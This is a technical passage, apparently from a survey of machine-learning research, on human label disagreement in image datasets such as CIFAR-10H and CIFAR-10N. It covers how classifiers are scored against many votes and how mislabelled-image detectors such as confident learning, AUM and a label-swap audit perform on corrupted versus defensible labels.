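About 5% of single labels in CIFAR-10H differ from the reference, compared with 17% to 18% in CIFAR-10N. Both sets of images come from the same collection, so they are probably about equally ambiguous, but the two groups of researchers collected the labels differently.

| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,571 | 747 |
| Images per person | 200 | 201 on average, but very uneven |
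| Base pay per image | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents, plus a shared bonus for doing more tasks |
| Time limit | None | Two minutes for ten images |
| Average time per image | About 4.5 seconds, including practice and checks | About 4.7 seconds |
| Quality control | Practice phase and attention checks | Rejection of people whose answers followed a fixed pattern |

Wei and colleagues attribute the lower error rate of CIFAR-10H to its controls, and argue that their own set is closer to real labelling work. But excluding people who failed the attention checks can't explain much of the gap. Those 14 people supplied 2,800 labels, about half a percent of the total, so including them would have raised the error rate by only about half a percentage point even if every label was wrong. Average time per image doesn't explain the gap either, because it was about the same for both sets. Knowing that checks were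 coming may have made the other labellers more careful.

Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10N images at random into ten batches, so each batch should be about equally ambiguous. Yet the average error rate of single labels was 25.1% in the third batch and 13.3% in the fifth. In the "worst" label set, 59.4% of the third batch's images count as noisy, against 30.4% of the fifth's. Wei and colleagues suspect that more people submitted careless answers for the third batch.

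Majority voting removed most of this difference. The error rate after voting was 7.1% in the fifth batch and 10.8% in the third, as one would expect if the extra mistakes were mostly careless ones that fell on different images. But if each label in the fifth batch had independently had the same 13.3% chance of being wrong, two or more of the three labels would have been wrong on only 4.9% of images, rather than 7.1%. Annotators must have tended to disagree with the reference labels on the same images.

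Those images may be ambiguous, but ambiguity alone can't explain why a vote of three people in CIFAR-10N does worse than a single person in CIFAR-10H. How ambiguous an image looks depends partly on how researchers display it. Wei and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10N images as 32 by 32 pixels and the CIFAR-100N images as enlarged to 96 by 96. If annotators saw the CIFAR-10N images at their original size, about that of a small icon, they may have been unable to make out details that people in the CIFAR-10H study could see.

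If the images were equally ambiguous in both studies, ambiguity could account for at most about 5 of the 17.7 percentage points of single-label noise in CIFAR-10N. The rest, over 70% of the total, would come from how the labels were collected. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to treat CIFAR-10N's noise rate as a measure of how ambiguous CIFAR-10 is.

### Scoring a prediction against many votes

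When each image has only one label, researchers usually score a classifier by its top-1 accuracy, which is how often its most probable class matches that label. If they collect many votes per image, they can also compare all the classifier's probabilities with the human soft label.

The most common measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If h_k is the share of people who chose class k and m_k is the model's probability for that class, then

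KL = h₁ ln(h₁/m₁) + h₂ ln(h₂/m₂) + … + h_K ln(h_K/m_K).

Suppose people split 60/40 between deer and horse, and one model predicts 99/1 while another predicts 60/40. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18 nats, for the first model and 0 for the second. The order of h and m matters, since exchanging them would give the first model 0.46 nats.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the result.

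| Measure | Prediction of 99/1 | Prediction of 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Top class matches the majority label | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.0002 | 0.32 |
| Brier score against the 60/40 vote | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the vote | 0.39 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the vote | 1.18 nats | 0 |

The two models have the same top-1 accuracy. The Brier score against the majority label is better for the overconfident model, because it counts the 40% of people who answered "horse" as wrong. Averaging the Brier score over individual votes avoids this, even without a soft label. The average is 0.78 for the first model and 0.48 for the second, the same difference of 0.30 as in the table.

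Peterson and colleagues also used two other measures, cross-entropy and second-best accuracy. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the human soft label, so it ranks models the same way as KL divergence. Second-best accuracy is how often the model's second choice matches the label people chose second most often. Shake-Shake, the most advanced of the eight networks they tested in 2019, was not among the three whose predictions were closest to the human labels.

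Measures that use all the votes also include accidental ones. Suppose 50 of 51 people label a picture "deer" and one clicks "ship" by accident. A model that gives "deer" a probability of 0.9999 and "ship" 0.0001 has a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats, even though nothing is wrong with its prediction. Its Brier score is less than 0.001, so that measure is much less sensitive to one stray vote.

Vote shares are less precise when fewer people label each image. For an image with a true split of 60/40, the share of votes for the first class has a standard error of 7 percentage points with 51 votes, 15 points with 10 votes and 28 points with 3 votes. Three votes can only give shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image, is a poor source of soft labels for individual images.

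### Calibration error with a majority label

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by the probability of their top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, point out that expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading if accuracy means agreement with the majority label. If people's votes split 60/40 on each of a hundred images, a model that predicts the same 60/40 split always chooses the majority class, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is only 60%, which gives it an ECE of 0.4. A model that predicts 99/1 for the same images has an ECE of 0.01, even though its predictions are much further from the human votes.

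They demonstrated the problem with ChaosNLI, a text dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. The dataset consists of sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators. An "oracle" that output the exact human votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the confidence of all a model's predictions by the same rule, lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. But its average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

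Scoring against individual votes removes the penalty for matching the human split, but ECE is still computed over groups of images. For example, half the images in a group might be clear, while the votes on the other half split 60/40. A model that gives its top class 80% on every image would have an ECE of 0, because 80% of the votes match that class on average, even though 80% doesn't match the vote share on any single image. ECE also ignores how the remaining probability is distributed, so a model that gives a deer–horse picture 60% deer and 40% ship can get a perfect score. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the prediction with the votes image by image, using total variation distance, the difference in entropy, and whether the model ranks the classes in the same order as people do.

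Correcting a model's probabilities doesn't require many votes per image. Tao and colleagues found that corrections based on majority labels leave models miscalibrated against the votes. Using all the votes reduced the calibration error by 55% to 87% relative to temperature scaling, and using one randomly chosen vote per image came within 0.6 percentage points of that. One vote is weak evidence about a single image, but over thousands of images the votes for each class appear in the right proportions, which majority labels would hide. This works only if each image's one vote comes from a randomly assigned person. The model also learns to reproduce people's mistakes along with their judgments.

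### DCIC and the number of labels

Schmarje and colleagues built DCIC (data-centric image classification), a benchmark of ten datasets with several human labels per image, to study how labelling effort affects a model. One dataset consists of computer-drawn circles and ellipses, some with colours or shapes between two classes, although the researchers describe all ten as real-world.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Average labels per image | Average agreement with the majority label |
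|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 10 | 51.1 | 95.4% |
| Plankton | 12,280 | 10 | 24.4 | 93.3% |
| Turkey (injuries) | 8,040 | 3 | 14.9 | 91.6% |
| Treeversity#1 (plants) | 9,489 | 6 | 14.8 | 88.6% |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | 7,240 | 3 | 15.3 | 85.1% |
| Benthic (seafloor life) | 4,867 | 10 | 4.5 | 82.6% |
| Synthetic (drawn shapes) | 15,000 | 6 | 98.9 | 74.4% |
| QualityMRI (scan quality) | 310 | 2 | 99.9 | 71.6% |
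| Treeversity#6 (plants) | 9,826 | 6 | 35.5 | 66.5% |
| Pig (tail injuries) | 10,237 | 4 | 7.3 | 65.3% |

The two Treeversity sets come from the same collection of plant photographs, which volunteers tagged with what they saw. Treeversity#1 uses only the answers of people who gave an image exactly one of the six possible tags, while Treeversity#6 also includes people who gave several. Agreement is 22 points lower in Treeversity#6. The selected images differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably arises because a photograph can show, for example, both a leaf and a flower, and people who can give both tags will do so. CIFAR-10H, the usual test bed for this kind of research, has the highest agreement of the ten sets.

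The benchmark has two phases. First, researchers apply a method to some of the human labels to try to improve them. Then they train a fixed model on the resulting labels and compare its predictions with all the votes for a separate set of test images, mainly by KL divergence. Keeping the second model fixed helps show whether a method produced better labels or merely had a better classifier. Schmarje and colleagues ran 3,456 experiments with 20 methods, including a baseline that passed the labels on unchanged.

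Their main finding is that one annotation per image isn't enough, although the first is by far the most useful. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 69% as the share of images with one label grew to 100%, but only to about 72% with up to ten labels per image.

In one comparison, researchers kept the total number of labels equal to the number of images but varied how they distributed them. With soft-label training, putting five labels on each of a fifth of the images, or ten on each of a tenth, matched human votes more closely, as measured by lower KL divergence, than spreading the labels more widely. Accuracy, however, improved as more images had a label. A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore need to choose between accuracy and realistic probabilities.

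With ten labels per image, none of the methods beat the baseline, which trained on the average of the votes. Some were designed to remove label noise and may have removed real disagreement along with the mistakes. The methods may also have performed worse because Schmarje and colleagues didn't tune their settings for each dataset.

The paper suggests that ambiguity is a main reason extra labels help. The benchmark can't confirm this, because averaging ten votes also cancels out accidental labelling errors. Most of the paper also uses "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms.

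### Certainty ratings for video frames

A 50/50 vote can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the people were certain of one answer and half of the other. Researchers can distinguish these cases using the percentage ratings in SQUID-E, the set of video frames whose true events are known. Sanders and colleagues collected six ratings for each rated frame, or 10,800 in all.

The rank correlation between different people's ratings was 0.673. Five months later, five of the annotators each rated 60 of their frames again, and their new ratings had an average correlation of 0.788 with their old ones. Much of the disagreement between people therefore resembles one person's inconsistency between two occasions. The rest may come from lasting differences between people. Sanders and colleagues give the example of a Japanese royal wedding, which viewers who had followed the news would recognise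 at once. They also suggest that people notice different parts of a picture and use the percentage scale differently.

SQUID-E records the true event, so researchers can use it to measure how accuracy changes with human certainty. Sanders and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary, mostly clear event photographs and another on SQUID-E frames. Both classified images as a birthday party, a wedding, a parade or a protest.

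| People's average rating for the true event | Trained on clear photographs | Trained on SQUID-E |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 34% correct | 51% correct |
| 20–40% | 47% | 49% |
| 40–60% | 53% | 70% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 67% |
| 80–100% | 75% | 81% |
| All rated frames | 61% | 70% |
| Clear photographs | 93% | 71% |

Training on ambiguous frames helped with other ambiguous frames but lowered accuracy on clear photographs by 22 points. The classifier had only four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, whereas people had to consider any event that might appear in a video. Its 51% in the first row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it detected something people missed. Three existing systems that chose among 504 verbs were right on 52% to 59% of the parade and protest frames with ratings above 80%, and on at most 2% of those with ratings below 20%.

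Calibration error is also more meaningful here than with majority labels. If a frame looks 60% likely to show a wedding, similar frames should come from weddings about 60% of the time, and this can be checked against the videos. Among the training methods that Sanders and colleagues compared, those with lower calibration error against the true event also tended to give predictions closer to people's ratings. For models trained on clear photographs, focal loss had a calibration error of 0.42 and a mean squared difference from the human ratings of 0.11, compared with 0.57 and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout. But six ratings are too few to describe how opinion varies on a single frame, and all the annotators were in the United States.

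### Whether models are unsure about the same images as people

Singh and Pakrashi tested eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ contains about 35,700 small greyscale photographs of faces, each with three to ten votes on which of eight expressions it shows, such as sadness, fear or contempt. No one recorded what the people in the photographs felt, so the FER+ labels can only describe how others read their faces.

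The eight classifiers came from three network families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) and were trained on hard labels, which for FER+ were majority labels. Singh and Pakrashi counted people as divided on an image if even one vote differed, and the models as divided if any of the eight chose a different class.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| All eight models unanimous | 83.5% | 56.3% |
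| Models unanimous but people divided | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Models unanimous, among images where people agreed | 93% | 81% |
| Models unanimous, among images where people were divided | 78% | 46% |
| Rank correlation between one model's entropy and the entropy of the votes | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |

They conclude that model uncertainty does not reliably indicate which images people find ambiguous, and that using it to decide which cases need a human expert could be unsafe. Averaging the entropy of all eight models improved the correlations only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

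The 50.4% figure for CIFAR-10H overstates the problem, because it compares 51 people with eight models. If every voter has a 5% chance of dissenting on an image, eight voters agree unanimously 66% of the time and 51 voters only 7% of the time. Many of the "divided" images may also be clear pictures with one accidental vote. Accidental votes would also weaken the rank correlation, because they affect the order of thousands of nearly unanimous images. A fairer test would compare the models with random groups of eight people, or count only images on which a second class received a substantial share of the votes.

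The FER+ result is harder to explain away. Each face had at most ten human votes, close to the number of models, yet people disagreed on 59% of the faces on which all eight models agreed. Singh and Pakrashi also looked at the 49.1% of faces on which the models' average confidence was above 95%. The human votes on these faces had a mean entropy of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for a 9–1 vote. The corresponding figure on CIFAR-10H was 0.057, between the values for one and two dissenting votes out of 51.

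Singh and Pakrashi see the models' confidence as a predictable result of training on hard labels, which don't show how divided people were. The models' unanimous predictions usually matched the reference label. Among images where the models were unanimous and people were not, most of the models disagreed with the reference label on only 8 of 5,044 in CIFAR-10H and on 103 of 1,195 faces in FER+.

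## Experiments on detecting mislabelled images

A detector either scores how likely each recorded label is to be wrong or flags the suspicious ones. Most detectors rely on a classifier trained on the same labels they are checking. This works because a network usually learns patterns shared by many images before it memorises exceptions. A network trained on thousands of correctly labelled trucks will at first classify a truck labelled "frog" as a truck, and the detector can use this disagreement to find the wrong label. With enough further training, the network predicts "frog", so the disagreement disappears.

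*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) groups detectors by whether the classifier has already trained on the image being checked, how the detector measures disagreement between the classifier's prediction and the label, and how it combines predictions from different epochs (passes through the training data).

### Three labels and the main signals

Suppose a classifier processes three handwritten digits. The first is a clear 4 labelled 4, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.99. The second is a clear 4 labelled 9, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.001. The third could be a 4 or a 9, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and is labelled 9. That label is defensible, but a benchmark with 4 as the reference label counts it as an error.

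The table assumes that all the remaining probability goes to the other digit and that the predictions stay the same throughout training.

| Signal | Clear 4 labelled 4 | Clear 4 labelled 9 | 60/40 digit labelled 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.92 |
| Area under the margin | +4.6 | −6.9 | −0.4 |
| Mean probability (dataset cartography) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Confident learning | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged only if the threshold for 4 is 0.6 or lower |
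| Signed entropy, per epoch | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.67 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the recorded label's probability. A cut-off of 2 would flag only the corrupted label. A cut-off of 0.7 would also flag the 60/40 digit, whose recorded label has a probability of 0.4. If that digit were labelled 4, its loss would be 0.51 and it would not be flagged. A classifier may also give a probability of 0.4 to the correct label of a clear but unusual picture, so a middling loss doesn't prove that an image is ambiguous.

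Area under the margin (AUM) averages an image's margin over the training epochs. The margin is the recorded label's logit minus the highest other logit, where logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the 60/40 digit, whose recorded label has probability 0.4, has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4. Ranking images by margin places this digit well apart from the one with the corrupted label. A rule that flags every negative margin flags both. A failure screen, which selects images for a hard benchmark because chosen models misclassify them, also selects both.

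Dataset cartography averages the probability that the model gives the recorded label over the epochs and measures how much it varies. It calls examples with high variation "ambiguous", meaning that the model's predictions are unstable, not that people would disagree. If the probability for the 60/40 digit stays at 0.4, its variation is zero. Cartography would call a clear 4 ambiguous if its probability were 0.05 for the first half of training and 0.95 for the second, because the standard deviation would be 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5.

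Second-split forgetting trains a network on one part of the data, then continues training on another part. It records when the network permanently stops predicting each label from the first part. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* that labels the network forgets quickly are often wrong. The network should soon forget the label 9 on the clear 4. But it may forget the label 9 on the 60/40 digit just as fast if the second part contains similar shapes that are mostly labelled 4. The method only checks the network's top prediction, so it can't distinguish a label with a probability of 0.4 from one with a probability of 0.001.

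### Confident learning's thresholds

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, give each class its own threshold. Their default method has three steps:

1. Train several classifiers on different parts of the data, so that each image's probabilities come from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the class's probability over all the images recorded as that class. This average is the threshold.
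3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable of them. Flag the image if that class differs from the recorded label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the image out of the count.

Whether the method flags the 60/40 digit labelled 9 depends on the threshold for 4. If images labelled 4 have an average probability of 0.95 for that class, then 0.6 is too low and the method doesn't flag the digit. But suppose 40% of the images labelled 4 are really other digits, to which the classifier gives an average probability of only 0.02 for 4. The threshold then falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.58, and the method flags the digit even though neither the image nor its label has changed.

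Northcutt and colleagues also describe versions that estimate how many labels are wrong and then remove that many, starting with the least probable. These can remove the 60/40 digit even when the threshold rule does not flag it.

The method assumes that every image has one true class and that the chance of a labelling error depends only on that class. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it finds exactly the mislabelled images in an ideal case where the classifier gives all images of a class the same probabilities. They extend the proof to imperfect classifiers whose errors don't move a probability across its threshold. But if both digits are 4s, the ideal case gives the clear one and the 60/40 one the same probabilities, so it can't represent ambiguity in a single image.

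On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", the parent class. Northcutt and colleagues call these images mislabelled but also use them as an example of overlapping classes. A missile is a projectile, so the labels are defensible.

### Entropy with a sign

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a network's predictions usually become less uncertain during training, but stay uncertain for images with wrong labels. Entropy, which measures this uncertainty, isn't enough to identify these images, because predictions for difficult but correctly labelled images can stay uncertain too. The method counts the entropy as positive in epochs when the predicted class matches the label and negative when it doesn't. The sum over all epochs is called the signed entropy integral, and a low value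 suggests that the image is mislabelled.

Li, Zheng and colleagues set a cut-off by moving a small random share of the training images into an invented extra class. They then flag any image that scores below the average for the moved images.

This method makes the 60/40 digit, at −0.67 per epoch, look much more suspicious than the corrupted label, at −0.01. If that digit were labelled 4, it would score +0.67 and look more trustworthy than the clear, correctly labelled digit. This order depends on the predictions staying constant. In real training, a network is uncertain about most images at first, so a corrupted label can build up a large negative total before the network becomes confident. Still, two defensible labels for the same image can end up at opposite ends of the ranking. Li, Zheng and colleagues designed the method for datasets with one label per image and describe ambiguous annotations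 as outside its scope.

### How researchers score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

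F1 depends heavily on the noise rate. Flagging every label as wrong gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the noise rate, so the F1 score is 0.75 when 60% of labels are wrong and 0.18 when 10% are.

Pickler and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by having each detector flag as many labels as the benchmark counts as wrong. They then report the share of those wrong labels that the detector missed. This can force a detector to flag defensible labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, a detector that flagged all 494 corrupted labels would still have to flag 384 more to reach the benchmark's count of 878. It would get a perfect score only if those 384 were the defensible labels that differ from the reference.

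Tests with symmetric noise largely avoid the problem, so they provide little evidence about how detectors handle ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10, a uniform flip has only a one-in-nine chance of producing the label of the most similar class, or the other plausible label for an image that fits two classes. Nearly all the wrong labels are therefore obvious errors, like a clear 4 labelled 9. A detector can do very well on such a test without having to distinguish a defensible label from a corrupted one.

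### Artificial errors and human errors

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, found that many detectors had been tested only on easy kinds of error. Of the 18 methods they reviewed, only one had a published measurement of how well it detected instance-dependent errors. They built a benchmark, H-CAT, and used it to compare 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, running more than 14,000 combinations of method, difficulty, share of affected examples, dataset, network and random seed.

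The main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some changed the labels uniformly, by class, or according to plausible confusions such as 1 with 7. Others changed the images, for example by adding noise, shifting an object partly out of the frame, or substituting unrelated pictures. Uniform label errors and unrelated pictures were much easier to detect than instance-dependent errors and unusual views. AUM, dataset cartography and Data-IQ, which all track a model's confidence during training, performed best overall. Most methods did worse as the share of difficult examples approached half.

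H-CAT has no category for ambiguous images. Its mislabelled examples have a wrong label on an unchanged image, and its altered and unusual images keep their correct labels. A 60/40 digit labelled 9 fits neither description. Seedat and colleagues also caution that these methods can't identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains, so a high score shows only that an example is hard.

In more than 200 experiments, Srikanth and colleagues compared artificial errors with the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Their confidence-based noise replaces an image's label with the most probable other class, according to a model trained on the original labels. For a clear image the new label is wrong, but for a 60/40 digit with 4 as its reference label, the new label is 9, which is defensible.

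All five detectors in the table use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The zero-shot detector flags an image if another class name fits it better than the recorded one. SimiFeat compares an image's label with the labels of similar images, and TracIn measures how strongly training on an example affects the model's loss on that example. SEMD, Srikanth and colleagues' own detector, trains a simple classifier on CLIP's features and then applies confident learning. The table gives F1 scores, and each heading includes the noise rate. The last row is calculated from the noise rates alone.

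| Detector | CIFAR-10, symmetric (60%) | CIFAR-10, one wrong class per true class (30%) | CIFAR-10, confidence-based (10%) | CIFAR-10N, human (17%) | CIFAR-100N, human (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| SimiFeat | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.884 | 0.770 |
| TracIn | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.774 |
| Confident learning, full network | 0.765 | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.744 |
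| SEMD | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.739 |
| Flagging every label | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Different noise rates make scores hard to compare across columns, but the rankings are informative. SEMD came first or second on all three kinds of artificial noise, fourth of five on CIFAR-10N, and last on CIFAR-100N. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that its predictions are more similar to the human annotators' labels. A classifier trained on those labels can learn the annotators' habits along with the classes, so that wrong labels that follow those habits don't stand out. The zero-shot detector doesn't train on the labels, and it had the highest score on CIFAR-100N despite doing badly on most of the artificial noise.

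Pickler and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2025, covers 17 settings, including web photographs and tables of numbers. The next table shows the share of wrong labels that each detector missed when the number of labels it flagged equalled the number that were wrong. In the second column, each changed label was switched to one particular other class. The last detector averages a model's probabilities over all epochs and then calculates the margin from those averages.

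| Detector | CIFAR-10, one wrong class per true class (20%) | CIFAR-10, symmetric (20%) | CIFAR-10, symmetric (50%) | CIFAR-10N, aggregate (9%) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80% | 80% | 50% | 91% | 60% |
| Loss at the last epoch | 13.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 33.9% | 15.8% |
| AUM | 8.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Dataset cartography | 8.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
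| Confident learning, default rule | 23.1% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 52.5% | 27.8% |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 6.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 12.6% |

The last detector was a new combination, which Pickler and colleagues recommend as a default because it was at or near the top in most settings. Confident learning is at a disadvantage here because it produces a list of flagged labels rather than a full ranking. But even when the new detector flagged the same number of aggregate labels as confident learning, it missed fewer errors (44.6% against 54.6%).

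The aggregate labels, which are majority votes of three people, contain far fewer errors than the "worst" labels, but every detector missed a larger share of those errors. With fewer errors to find, the detectors could also flag fewer labels, which makes the task harder. Voting probably contributes too, because it removes many isolated slips. The remaining errors are mostly labels that at least two people chose independently, and these are more likely to be defensible or to reflect a shared mistake.

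Pickler and colleagues count ambiguity as one cause of label noise, and they assume that a specialist gives every flagged image its correct label. But an ambiguous digit, split 60/40 between two classes and labelled 9, may need no correction.

Scores for the signed entropy integral raise the same problem. On CIFAR-100N, it had an F1 score of 0.81, against 0.79 for SimiFeat, 0.75 for AUM and 0.68 for confident learning. But a detector also gains credit on that benchmark for flagging the label "man" on a photograph of a man holding a flatfish. Li, Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays whose labels came from written reports, and took the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth. There it scored 0.84 and AUM scored 0.80, but a reading shared by two of the five radiologists would still count as an error.

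### The label-swap audit

Most of these signals weaken once a network has memorised its wrong labels, which is a problem for anyone who receives a finished model and its training data but no copies of the model from earlier in training. In November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues proposed a detector for this situation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

Their label-swap audit uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss on an example. Once the network has fitted a label, right or wrong, the whole gradient becomes small. The audit therefore ignores its size and keeps only its pattern. If g(y) is the gradient for an example with label y, the gradient allocation is

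q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of all the entries of |g(y)|).

Li, Fan and colleagues show that the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the label's probability, and that this factor cancels in the division. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.999, the factor shrinks from 0.6 to 0.001, but this does not directly affect the allocation. The rest of the gradient can still change during training.

The audit then works as follows:

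1. It calculates each example's allocation under its recorded label and averages the allocations of all examples with the same recorded label.
2. For each example, it finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation.
3. It recalculates the allocation as if the example had that class as its label.
4. For both labels, it takes the similarity to that label's class average and subtracts the highest similarity to any other class average. It flags the example if the new label gives the higher result.

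An allocation depends on both the image and the label. The allocation for a cat image labelled "dog" doesn't fit those of the dogs, because the image is different, or those of the cats, because the label is different. If the label is changed to "cat", both the image and the label match the cats. The audit needs no threshold or clean labels, and it checks 5,000 images in 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics card.

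Li, Fan and colleagues trained two pretrained networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, until the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong labels. Across 22 combinations of network and noisy labels, the audit averaged an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.888 for the best alternative that used only the final model and 0.838 for the loss. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit of ViT-S flagged 72% of the labels that differ from the reference, with 97% precision.

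The audit is much less necessary if someone has kept an early copy of the model. On the same labels, the loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the audit at the end of training. Confident learning did about as well as the audit in 11 settings (0.969 against 0.958), but it required training four more models.

The audit's recall varied greatly with the kind of error. These results are for ViT-S at the end of training.

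| Labels that differ from the reference | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels moved to a similar class | 86% |
| 1,000 species, labels moved to a random species | 97% |
| 1,000 species, labels moved to a related species | 49% |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels from the same group of classes as the reference | 28% |
| CIFAR-100N, other human labels | 54% |
| CIFAR-10H, images on which under 90% of annotators chose the reference class | 11–18% |
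| CIFAR-10H, other images | 39% |

### Missed errors or defensible labels

For the CIFAR-10H test, Li, Fan and colleagues gave each image the label of one randomly chosen annotator. About 260 of the 5,000 labels they audited (5.2%) differed from the reference. Of these "wrong" labels, 62% were on images for which fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the reference class, compared with 10% of the right labels.

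This contrast doesn't prove that the labels are defensible, because a random draw is more likely to pick a dissenting vote when an image has many of them, whether those votes reflect ambiguity or mistakes. The percentages imply that about 635 of the 5,000 images had agreement below 90%. Roughly 160 of those images (25%) received a label that differed from the reference, compared with about 100 of the other 4,365 (2.3%).

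The audit found 18 to 29 of the 160 labels on the disputed images and about 39 of the 100 on the others, so about 70% of the labels it missed were on disputed images. Many of these misses may be correct decisions to leave a defensible label alone. If an image resembles both a deer and a horse, changing its label from one to the other may barely improve the fit.

The result for similar classes supports this interpretation. When the researchers changed CIFAR-10 labels to a similar class, for example from truck to automobile, the audit found 86% of the changed labels. Similarity between classes therefore can't by itself explain a recall of 11% to 18%. But the two tests differ in noise rate and in how much data the network trained on, so ambiguity may not account for the whole gap.

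The audit also missed many labels that were probably wrong. At least 90% of annotators agreed on each of the remaining CIFAR-10H images, so most of the differing labels there are probably slips, but the audit missed 61% of them. It also missed about half of the labels that the researchers had changed to a related species, and they had chosen those changes without regard to what the photograph showed. The audit's failure to flag a label is therefore not good evidence that the label is defensible.

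Splitting the images by agreement is also too coarse to settle the question. Suppose 40 people label a picture "deer", ten label it "horse" and one labels it "ship". Agreement is below 90%, so "horse" and "ship" both count as wrong labels on a disputed image, although only "horse" is probably defensible. CIFAR-10H includes the votes for every class, so the researchers could have sorted the wrong labels by how many people chose each one.

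Confident learning looks much better than the audit on CIFAR-10H, with an AUC of 0.981 against 0.900. It flagged 4.1% of the labels with a precision of 83%, so it found about 170 of the 260 labels that the benchmark counts as wrong. Even if it found all 100 of those on undisputed images, it must have flagged at least 70 of the 160 on disputed images, or 44%, compared with 11% to 18% for the audit. The benchmark counts all of those extra flags as successes, but some of the flagged labels are probably defensible.

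### Scoring corrupted and defensible labels separately

A fairer test would divide the labels that differ from the reference into corrupted labels and defensible alternatives, and score each group separately. The next table compares two invented detectors to show the difference this can make. Both check the dataset of 10,000 images described earlier, and both wrongly flag 30 labels that match the reference.

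| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted labels flagged, out of 494 | 470 (95%) | 400 (81%) |
| Defensible alternatives flagged, out of 384 | 20 (5%) | 350 (91%) |
| Recall, if every difference counts as an error | 56% | 85% |
| Precision, if every difference counts as an error | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged labels that are corrupted | 90% | 51% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank B higher on both precision and recall. But A finds more of the corrupted labels, and deleting every label B flags would remove almost as many defensible labels as corrupted ones.

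An overall AUC can hide the same difference, because it is a weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups. In this dataset, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 for corrupted labels and 0.80 for defensible alternatives would have an overall AUC of about 0.91, the same as a detector that scored 0.91 on both.

The test needs answer sets that people have reviewed, or enough careful votes per image to tell a common second reading from an accidental click. It should also include clear images wrongly labelled as similar classes, so that a detector can't succeed just by finding absurd labels such as "frog" on a truck. Researchers could train on the same ambiguous images several times with different labels. For example, a digit that 60% of people read as a 4 and 40% as a 9 might be labelled 4 in one run, 9 in another and 2 in a third. A detector of corrupted labels should flag only the 2. One that often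 flags all three labels is probably reacting to the image's ambiguity, while one that flags the 9 and the 2 but not the 4 is treating every label except the majority one as wrong.

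## Experiments on training with ambiguous and corrupted labels

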